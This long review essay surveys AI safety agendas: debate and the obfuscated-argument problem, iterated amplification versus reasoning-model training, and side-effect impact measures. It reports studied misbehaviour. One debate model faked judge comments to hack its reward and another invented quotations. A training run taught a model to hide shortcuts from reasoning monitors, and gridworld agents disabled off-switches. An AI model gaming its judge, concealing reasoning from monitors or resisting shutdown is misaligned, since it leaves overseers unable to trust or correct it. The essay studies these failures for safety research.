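In the example of the primes, Bob always knew which of Alice's figures was false. For *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters were evasive and used words ambiguously, so Barnes and Christiano changed the rules. One new rule, designed for AI debaters, lets a system question a saved copy of its opponent about what an earlier statement meant. The new rules dealt with these tricks, but Barnes and Christiano found none that would stop obfuscated arguments, in which the honest debater, unlike Bob, cannot tell which step is false.

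RSA-2048 illustrates the problem. It is a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has found, although a quick test proves they exist. A dishonest debater can still argue that there are none by claiming that no prime factor is smaller than some number X and that none is larger. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number.

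A judge might see through this example after learning that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. Barnes and Christiano found the physics arguments harder to see through. In their recipe, a dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then supports the subclaim in the same way. After many rounds the argument contains some false steps, but neither debater knows which they are.

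Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. The honest debater can only say that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a true argument of the same length. The judge would have to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the false one, so the debate would save almost no work.

This threatens the hard core directly, because the lie is easy to tell but too hard for the honest debater to refute. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust answers only to questions in MA, a much smaller class than PSPACE. MA contains the questions whose answers have a short proof that a fast judge with access to random numbers can check. Barnes and Christiano thought iterated amplification might have the same limit.

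The evidence came from a few physics questions, and Barnes has since said the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics. They might have done better with several independent lines of evidence than with one long chain of reasoning.

### Asking for odds instead of flaws

Researchers first tried to help an honest debater with limited computing power by giving up the short debate. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), that debater can win, but the debaters have to write out the complete argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to following a single branch. Alice, the prover, still breaks a claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one and only says how likely each is to be true.

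Suppose Bob gives a claim a 60% chance of being true. Alice says this is too low and breaks the claim into two subclaims that must both hold. Bob gives each a 90% chance, independently of the other, which implies 81% for the original claim. Bob's figures are now inconsistent. Alice predicted the direction of the inconsistency, so her average reward is proportional to the 21-point gap. She then chooses a subclaim for the next round. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's new figures, and that round carries the largest reward.

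Suppose Alice defends a false claim with 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. Bob can say that one is certainly false and that each has a 1% chance of being the false one. These probabilities are consistent with the claim being false, and Alice can expect to gain almost nothing whichever subclaim she chooses, so Bob wins without finding the flaw.

But a dishonest Bob could say the same about a true argument with 100 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore promise success only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. For an argument that needs all of its 100 subclaims to hold, ρ is 100.

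A majority of studies is usually much more stable. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and 66 do. Overturning the majority takes at least 17 errors among those 66, so ρ is 66 / 17, or about 3.9. If only 50 papers support the claim, one error is enough to overturn the majority, so ρ is 50.

With a stable argument and d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. With five levels, that is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and one in a trillion for ρ = 100, which is far too small to train on. Bob's compute must also grow with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion, so the theorem is still far from a practical method.

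The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the error. In the corrected version, an honest Bob can defeat even an unstable false argument, so the protocol fails by rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones.

Barnes admired the mathematics but commented that it should not greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She had always seen the problem as telling a long honest argument from an obfuscated one, and a judge could already stay safe by distrusting every argument that might be obfuscated. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples from 2020. This seems right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues made the safe response precise and gave Bob a way to carry it out, but their protocol still cannot establish true claims that need long, fragile arguments.

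### How far any protocol can go

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a simpler protocol. Alice states which subclaims are true, and Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in them. If the conclusion is too sensitive, she loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random for the next round.

To find the right odds for each pick, Bob gives subclaim i a weight tᵢ. He makes the total of the weights as small as possible, on the condition that

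Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion

He then picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight. In the 66-paper example, every supporting paper gets a weight of 1/17 and the total is 66/17, the same ρ as before. If Alice is lying about the majority, at least 17 of the 66 papers do not support her, so a random pick has at least a 17/66 chance (about 26%) of being one of them.

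The chance of catching a lie over d levels is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that chance is 1 in 1,024, and about 3,000 repetitions would catch a lie 95% of the time. The full tree, with 99 subclaims at each step, has about 9.5 billion tips. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues could guarantee only that Bob has a good reply to each of Alice's strategies, and that it works on average.

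Li and colleagues also proved that if a protocol can use human judgement only by asking questions and reading the answers, it needs on the order of ρᵈ questions, so no other protocol of this kind could do substantially better. They suggest looking for ways to avoid this assumption, perhaps by using what Bob knows. Their own protocol requires him to know very little, since he only works out the structure of the argument and then samples from it, whereas the 2018 protocol depended on him finding the lie.

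All these theorems describe how skilled debaters would play, but they do not establish whether training produces such debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn from verdicts what the judge will accept. It constructs cases in which opposed debaters never learn the right answers, although cooperating debaters do after a fixed number of mistakes.

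The judge may also sometimes err. In ordinary online learning, the learner's error rate can fall to the rate of errors in the feedback, but in debate there are cases where k wrong verdicts cause at least on the order of d × k mistakes, where d is the number of mistakes the best learner would make with a perfect judge. These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that real debates resemble them, but they suggest that an occasional wrong verdict could matter more than it seems.

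### A critic for a weaker judge

Buhl, Irving and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute outlined in 2025 how debate might support a safety case, a structured argument that a particular AI system is safe to use. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal explain in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that the outline assumes debate gives training a trustworthy reward. It also needs assumptions about whether training converges, whether the debaters explore enough strategies and whether obfuscated arguments can be overcome. Elasky and colleagues tested one part of this, namely whether a weaker AI judge labels a stronger model's answers more accurately after hearing a debate.

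Earlier results were mixed. Debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. When the judge could see everything, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found weak effects or none. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), debate worked better than three other forms of oversight at a given gap in ability, but all four worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger.

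Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and showed the judge the whole problem. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. A critic, free to agree, gave its opinion, and the judge decided whether the solution was right. The baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer argues alone. The score averages the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones.

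| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues found that for debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition was met in the last two pairings. Five pairings are too few to separate the effects of these conditions from the effect of general ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by the same researchers,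 describes the requirement as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single critique gave most of the benefit. The experiment is therefore good evidence that critics help, but it provides little evidence about long exchanges in which one debater traces the other's lie to a single step. The critic may also agree with the proposer, so it is not the opponent that the 2018 theorem requires.

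### Training against a judge

Debate was always meant for training, where a model has thousands of chances to discover what fools its judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both debaters, Alice and Bob, on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. Alice wrote a solution, Bob criticised it, and the judge voted eight times on whether her final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

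In the baseline, which had no Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her answers got worse. She learned to insert comments that posed as the judge's own, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer and Alice's accuracy did not collapse. Her peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% when rewards were based on the correct answers, so debate closed 45% of a 4.7-point gap. Some of the extra stability may come from slower training, since debate used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch went to Alice's solutions.

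Bob's behaviour is less encouraging. In early runs he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit his critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they think that without such limits, debate training by default teaches debaters to fool the judge. Telling Bob to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because his reward favoured attacking them. When the judge was not allowed to reason at length, Bob often made up quotations. Kenton and colleagues also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy also rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

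A separate test bears more directly on the hard core. Kenton and colleagues kept Alice's solutions fixed and based Bob's reward on the correct answers. Bob learned well when he was rewarded for saying correctly whether Alice was right, but he improved slowly when he had to convince the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy.

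In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long reading passages. They report that the agents collapsed into poor strategies. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, its probabilities were often close to 50%, and the prover's subclaims drifted from the question. But the prover's behaviour hardly changed in training, so this looks more like a failure to learn than learning to deceive. The models were small (1 to 8 billion parameters), the debates were short, and no test included a planted obfuscated argument. Guan and Hou say that the results do not refute the protocol.

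### People as judges

Human judges did better in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Its five experiments involved 507 people and covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several people's votes after a debate, with unequal weights, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

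These are real gains, but a judge who picks the right one of two options 57.6% of the time does little better than chance. Training on such verdicts would reward many falsehoods. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues add in *Confirmation Bias* that human evaluators make systematic errors, which a debater could learn to exploit, unlike random ones.

The contrast with AI judges is also less sharp than the title suggests. Without any prompting about what to believe, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both started far ahead of the human judges and had less room to improve. Still, Carro and colleagues found no comparable improvement in most of their other tests with AI judges. In groups of similar AI judges, a minority abandoned a right answer more often than it corrected a wrong one. Groups of different models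 showed the opposite pattern.

### A theorem with a new premise

The hard core in its 2018 form is wrong as a general claim about debaters with limited computing power. Some lies are easier to tell than to refute, and Li and colleagues showed that new rules alone will not change this. A narrower claim remains, that lies are easy enough to catch in arguments that do not depend on every step.

Carnot's theorem survived after physicists abandoned caloric theory because Clausius and Thomson gave its proof a new premise. The case for debate has similarly replaced the assumption of unlimited computing power with one of stability. But Carnot's limit still applied to every heat engine, while the new theorems cover only stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect science and law to supply many of these, since both usually weigh several pieces of evidence. But a mathematical proof or a large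 computer program can fail because of one mistake. Nobody has measured how many of the questions that matter for AI safety have stable arguments.

For the narrower claim, weak judges are a plausible outside obstacle. By 2023, researchers had documented AI judges' preference for long answers in work unrelated to defending debate. Judges are also improving, but debate is meant to supervise systems stronger than their judges, and those systems are improving too. Waiting for better judges will help only if they improve at checking objections at least as fast as debaters improve at inventing them.

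The agenda has made at least one successful prediction. Kenton and colleagues expected an extra round of debate to help more when the judge was weaker, and it did. Accuracy was nearly the same with a judge that could not reason at length and a rebuttal from Alice as with the normal judge and no rebuttal. This also points to longer reasoning by the judge as a rival method, because it achieved about as much as the extra round.

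Other work already uses parts of the method. Li and colleagues note that developers train models for mathematical reasoning by having one model criticise a proof and another criticise that criticism. If a single critique continues to give most of the benefit, debate will probably become part of ordinary training in this form. The recursive version, which was meant to work far beyond what the judge could check, would then remain a theorem about stable arguments.

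### Planting the flaws

None of the 2026 experiments tested debate on deliberately planted obfuscated arguments. A team could do this by using Barnes and Christiano's recipe to write false arguments, along with true arguments matched for length and subject. It would keep only the false arguments whose flaws the debaters, working alone, could locate no better than by guessing. The same judge would then hear debates between increasingly strong models.

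The team would need to report both how often the judge rejects false arguments and how often it accepts true ones, since a judge that rejects every long argument would score perfectly on the first measure. The team should also test the same judge without debaters, giving it as much computing time as the whole debate used.

If honest debaters won more often as the models grew stronger, on both kinds of argument, and the judge did clearly worse without them, then obfuscation would be a rarer problem than it looked in 2020 and debate would deserve a much larger trial. A falling honest win rate would mean that stronger debaters gain more from lying than from refuting lies, the opposite of what the agenda assumes. If the judge did just as well working alone with the extra time, developers would have no reason to use debate.

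## Did reasoning models revive iterated amplification or only absorb it?

In iterated amplification, a person works with AI systems instead of judging between them, as they would in debate. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a public transport system. A planner asks one copy of a model how useful each design would be, another what each would cost and a third what could go wrong. The planner then weighs the answers and chooses a design.

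*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses the name Amp(M) for this procedure. The whole loop is

M₀ → Amp(M₀) → M₁ → Amp(M₁) → M₂ → …

The step from M₀ to Amp(M₀) is called amplification because the person and the copies can answer harder questions together than either could alone. The next step, from Amp(M₀) to M₁, is distillation, which trains a new model to give the group's answers directly.

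The agenda's hard core is the claim that each step preserves a person's aims. A person chooses the subquestions and decides how to combine the answers, so a person would endorse every part of the reasoning. The method of splitting questions and the training method belong to the protective belt.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge a gap in this argument. The distilled model learns to match the group's answers, but it may reach them "in a totally different way". The 2020 overview describes a version that tries to close the gap by having Amp(M) inspect M during training.

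AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind published in 2017, used a loop with the same structure. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search through possible continuations found better ones. Training taught the network to imitate the search, which made the next search stronger. But the rules of Go also determined who had won each game, so training corrected habits that lost games. Amplification has no such external objective, which Christiano and colleagues call the key difference between their method and methods like AlphaGo Zero's.

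### How errors multiply

Suppose a person splits a question into four parts, and copies of the model split each part into four, then each of those into four again. That makes 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 tasks. If each is 99% reliable and one mistake spoils the result, the chance that all 85 are right is 0.99⁸⁵, or about 43%.

Distillation saves labour, since the person handles only four answers at a time, but it does not remove mistakes. A model trained on the bottom level is right 99% of the time. The level above is right only if its own work and all four of the answers it uses are right, which happens 95% of the time. The next level is right 81% of the time, and the top level 43%.

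Checking can change these figures a great deal. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) describes a system in which several copies of a model attempt each step until one answer leads by k votes. If there are two possible answers, each copy is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the winning answer is right with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and a lead of two votes, each piece is right 99.99% of the time, so all 85 are right 99.1% of the time. This takes only about two answers per piece. Cognizant, a technology company, used the method on a Towers of Hanoi puzzle that takes over a million steps and made no errors. Reasoning models working alone had failed at versions with more than about eight discs, which need only a few hundred moves.

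Voting does not help when every copy makes the same mistake. If one question in 200 misleads all of them in the same way, about 35% of 85-piece trees will contain at least one such question. The puzzle also came with an obvious way to divide it into moves, but the planner has to find a good way to divide the transport question, and a bad division can give a wrong result even if every answer is right.

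### The early experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five small computing problems. In one, a scrambled list gives the next item for each of 64 items, and the task is to find the item reached after a given number of steps. To take 12 steps, the "person" asks the model where 6 steps lead, and then where 6 more lead from there. At first the model's answers are no help, but the person can take two or three steps unaided. Once the model has learned to do the same, the two together can take up to seven steps, then 15, 31 and 63.

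The models learned almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation per question. They needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, depending on the problem, whereas the models trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. Accuracy fell slightly with each extra level of splitting.

This was good evidence that the loop can be stable without an outside objective. But as Christiano and colleagues point out, a short hand-written program took the person's place, so the result gave no evidence about people.

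Ought, a Californian nonprofit, ran experiments with people to test the underlying idea, which it called factored cognition. The idea is that people can solve a complex problem in small pieces, each handled by someone who sees little of the rest. In one experiment, programmers worked on a problem for ten minutes each and left notes for the next person. In another, participants judged arguments about film reviews one step at a time. The results were mixed, and Ought moved on to building an AI research assistant.

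In 2023 Ought's researchers reported more success with language models. They split questions about scientific papers into steps, looked for the step that had gone wrong and improved it. On one task, describing the placebo used in a medical trial, accuracy rose from 25% to 65%.

In 2021, an OpenAI team that included Christiano ran the closest test of the original plan on a real task, training GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, until one was left. People could judge each summary without reading the book. About 5% of the final summaries matched the quality of human ones, but many read like lists of events. A model given only one passage can't identify which details will matter 200 pages later, so some of what a good summary needs is lost before the passage summaries are combined.

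### Thinking longer, then distilling

Reasoning models, which became prominent with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method for training one, called R1, in January 2025. It first trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. According to Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*, DeepSeek then used R1-Zero's reasoning as the first training material for R1. After a long stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had the model produce many solutions and kept the good ones for further training.

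DeepSeek also used R1 to train smaller models. TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026) reports that DeepSeek collected about 800,000 of R1's worked solutions, filtered them for correctness and readability, and trained existing open models to imitate them. This stage used no reinforcement learning.

The argument for revival is that training reasoning models is the old loop with a different kind of amplification. A model that reasons for several pages can solve problems it would get wrong if it answered at once. Training on the results produces a better model, which can then solve harder problems the same way. Christiano and colleagues had allowed for copies that work one after another, and a long chain of thought is similar. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) even brought back the name, announcing language models trained by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", which the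 company described as an alignment strategy based on iterative self-improvement.

Even the loop differs in its distillation step. Models distilled from R1 imitate its whole chain of thought, so they still have to generate long reasoning before answering, while amplification was meant to compress the group's work into a single step.

### Correct answers instead of endorsed steps

A much larger difference is that nobody at DeepSeek had to approve R1-Zero's steps. A program rewarded the model for reaching the right answer and for using the required format. A passage quoted in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* explains that DeepSeek decided against using a neural network to score the answers or the steps because the model might learn to exploit the scorer. R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed several languages. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell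 slightly.

This makes reasoning models closer to AlphaGo Zero than to amplification. A checkable answer provides the training signal, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero, and the reasoning steps can be anything that leads to that answer.

Developers could try to restore endorsement by penalising steps they dislike. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports what happened when a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well, in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

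If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46. In a similar run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. So the first run's penalty probably changed what the model wrote without making it more honest. Google avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

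A model's reasoning can also become misleading when training doesn't penalize its content. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that some models learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. This happened when training included a common penalty for straying too far from the original model's outputs.

Google's result is strong evidence against combining approval of steps with rewards for outcomes, but weaker evidence against amplification. Shortcuts that worked were still rewarded, so the model had an incentive to keep taking them and stop mentioning them. A model that only imitates Amp(M) has no such incentive. But Christiano and colleagues expected many real applications to instead learn a reward from Amp(M) and train a model to maximise it. That model could earn more reward by looking good to the person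 and the copies, so the same problem could return.

### Can endorsed steps keep pace?

If models trained only on steps that people endorse were about as capable as models trained on outcomes, developers could keep the hard core. Early results on mathematics were encouraging. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two kinds of training produced similar rates of wrong answers on school word problems, but that models rewarded only for correct answers more often reached them through faulty reasoning. Their best method reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier work.

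The following year Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to harder problems. They trained one scorer on these judgements and another on final answers, and had each choose the best of 1,860 solutions to every problem. The step scorer chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, and the answer scorer for 72.4%. But they used the scorers only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. A model could learn to exploit a scorer during such training.

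Human reasoning may also be more useful than its small quantity suggests. *Didactic to Constructive* (2026) describes a way to turn expert solutions into material a model can learn from. With fewer than 1,000 of these solutions, the share of problems that Qwen models solved at least once in a fixed number of attempts rose by 10–25%. The method improves existing models with little data, but this result doesn't show that human examples could replace the long stage of reinforcement learning.

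A fair test would give two copies of the same model the same computing budget. Researchers would reward one copy only for steps that people had endorsed before they knew the final answer, and the other only for correct answers. They would then compare accuracy and the rate of hidden shortcuts as they increased the budget. Developers might accept a constant gap in accuracy, but if the gap kept growing, hardly any would use endorsed steps alone, even if those steps did preserve people's aims.

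### Teams that delegate

Some newer systems look more like amplification than a single chain of thought does, because they split questions and hand out the parts. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, keep a long document outside the model and let the model write code that searches it, cuts it up and calls further copies of the model on the pieces. Similarly, the "person" in the 2018 experiments never saw the whole problem. With GPT-5, the method typically scored 26% higher than summarising the document along the way, and handled inputs more than ten times as long as the model could normally read.

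*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that solve each subproblem in a separate workspace and pass only the answer back. Such models can call copies that call further copies. Christiano and colleagues had hoped this kind of recursion would produce something like an exponentially large team, but Zhang and colleagues normally allowed only one level. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with two open models, found that deeper recursion led to redundant calls, badly formatted output and much higher costs.

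A team of 1,000 Claude agents came much closer to that in November 2026. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) asked one lead agent and 999 helpers to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The team received 60 statements to prove, the necessary definitions and 47 results from an earlier formal proof. It finished in 28.7 hours without direction from a researcher.

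The hardest part was a theorem that Andrew Wiles's original proof relies on. One agent had put the chance of finishing it at under 1%. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), the lead put about 750 helpers on it, and they built a tree of 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep. If each subtask had a 99% chance of being right and went unchecked, the chance that all were right would have been about 3 in 100 billion. Lean checked the proofs, so errors could not build up.

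This is excellent evidence that deep decomposition can work. But Lean, rather than a person, checked the steps, and the statements to be proved were unambiguous. Few real tasks are like that. In Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a processor. Raymond (2026) reported for the Japanese magazine ASCII that Carlini put most of his effort into the tests, because the agents would work towards whatever the tests rewarded, even where the tests were wrong.

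| System | Who splits the problem | What decides that an answer is good |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification as planned in 2018 | A person, later with help from copies | The person's judgement |
| DeepSeek R1 | The model, within one chain of thought | Mostly whether the final answer is correct |
| Recursive language models | The model, by writing code | The copy that asked the question |
| The Fermat team | The lead agent and its helpers | Lean |

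Delegation is sometimes used to save money rather than to improve results. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* describes a setup where a strong model plans and cheaper ones do the work. On a test of web research, it reached 96% of the strong model's own performance at 46% of the cost. Amplification needs a group that does better than its best member, because otherwise there is no improvement to distil.

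An overseer's intentions can also get lost as agents delegate work to other agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents work well together when they treat one another as tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs, and struggle when they must deal with one another as equals. This is mildly encouraging for amplification, which uses only questions and answers. But after reviewing research on why teams of agents fail, Meiklejohn considers failures between agents the hardest to fix (*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, 2026). Agents misjudge what the others need to know, and better prompts don't solve the problem.

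Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicts that developers will soon train agents as teams instead of just giving them instructions. If the reward depends only on the team's result, the messages between agents may become as unreliable as the reasoning in Google's training run.

Researchers could measure the loss of intent directly by giving the lead agent a task with conditions that matter to the overseer but do not affect the score, such as a ban on contacting a company's customers. They would then check how often agents at each level still followed those conditions. If each handover preserved a condition 98% of the time, about 18% of the tasks ten levels down would have lost it. Voting would not restore it, because the copies at that level would never have received it. The most useful comparison would be between teams trained on results and teams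 trained on endorsed steps, since the hard core predicts that the second kind will lose fewer conditions.

### Absorbed, but not refuted

Reasoning models absorbed iterated amplification but did not revive it. In 2018 no language model could give a person much help with a hard question, so supporters of amplification could reasonably blame weak models for the lack of a realistic test. Models are now capable enough, and developers routinely use extra computation to get better answers and then train new models on them. But they have mostly replaced human endorsement with correct answers, passing tests and formal proofs. This leaves out the programme's hard core, which we can identify without hindsight because Christiano and colleagues had already written that the lack of an external objective set their method apart.

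The resemblance to Carnot's theorem breaks down because the hard cores were lost for different reasons. Experiments contradicted Carnot's belief in caloric, whereas AI developers left out human endorsement because correct answers were easier to use and produced strong models. Training on correct answers works in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result. For the transport plan, the real outcome may take ten years to appear, and people may still disagree about whether it was good. Outcome training has no reliable reward for such questions, which are the ones amplification was designed for. Obfuscated arguments may limit amplification there as well, but no rival method has yet replaced it for these questions.

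## Do impact measures lack a tool, or a quantity to measure?

Impact measures require much less of people than iterated amplification, in which people have to endorse each step of an AI system's reasoning. With an impact measure, a designer describes the task, and a formula discourages the agent from changing much else, including things nobody thought to forbid.

No list could cover every side effect an agent should avoid, such as deleting the user's files while removing a computer virus or breaking a vase while carrying a box across a room. Banning all irreversible changes would be too strict, because the agent could not break eggs to make an omelette. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore proposed a penalty that the agent weighs against its task reward. The agent goes around the vase because the penalty for breaking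 it outweighs the moment saved, but it still breaks the eggs because the omelette's reward is larger than the penalty.

The agenda's hard core is the claim that one general measure of impact can identify harmful side effects in many environments without anyone specifying what people value. The exact formula, the baseline (the state of the world used for comparison) and the weight of the penalty belong to the protective belt.

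### Lost options and attainable goals

An older kind of penalty checks whether the agent could still return the world to its starting state. Once the agent has broken one vase it cannot, so breaking ninety-nine more costs nothing extra. Krakovna's measure, relative reachability, avoids this by asking how many states of the world the agent has put out of reach:

d(x; b) = (1 / |S|) Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0)

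Here x is the current state, b is the baseline, and the sum runs over every state s in S, the set of possible states. R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a room has 200 possible arrangements, and pushing a crate into a corner makes 80 of them unreachable, the penalty is 80 / 200 = 0.4.

Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, thought that physical change was the wrong thing to count. A bomb that explodes in an empty desert rearranges a lot of sand but matters to nobody, whereas a bomb in a city ruins people's lives. He introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP) in *Towards a new impact measure* (2018). AUP penalises an action for changing how well the agent could achieve a set of auxiliary goals, which designers can generate at random. In its averaged form, the agent's reward is

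R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ / n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s, ∅ means doing nothing, n is the number of auxiliary goals, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Qᵢ is the Q-value for goal i, or how well you can achieve that goal if you take that action in that state (AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, 2021).

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, the weight is 1, and a crate stands between the agent and its destination.

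| Action | Task reward | Attainable values | Average change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 5, 4, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the crate into a corner | 10 | 5, 0, 6 | 1.33 | 8.67 |
| Go round | 9 | 5, 4, 5.5 | 0.17 | 8.83 |

The agent goes around the crate, although none of its goals is about keeping crates out of corners. If the penalty's weight were below about 0.86, the agent would push the crate, and if it were above 54, the agent would do nothing.

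AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, and penalising gains matters when the agent is about to be switched off. If the agent does nothing, it will soon be unable to achieve any goal. Disabling the switch would raise all its attainable values, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

### From gridworlds to SafeLife

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) compared the two measures in five gridworlds, tiny worlds made of squares, each with one side effect for the agent to avoid.

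| Side effect | AUP | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Avoided | Avoided | Caused |
| Bumping into a person | Avoided | Avoided | Caused |
| Disabling the off-switch | Avoided | Caused | Caused |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Avoided | Caused | Avoided |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Avoided | Avoided | Avoided |

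The successful AUP agent had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead, but a version that learned by trial and error disabled the off-switch. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 random auxiliary goals, but found that five were enough to protect the crate. They concluded that an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to achieve others, so preserving its ability to achieve a few arbitrary goals often does the same for the goal people care about.

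They attributed AUP's lead to its baseline and its penalty on gains, and expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same two choices. A revised version of Krakovna's paper partly supports this, because relative reachability with a baseline like AUP's avoided the side effects in all three of the main gridworlds that Krakovna and colleagues had designed. The prediction was a small success, though it concerned how formulas behave in worlds built to expose known faults.

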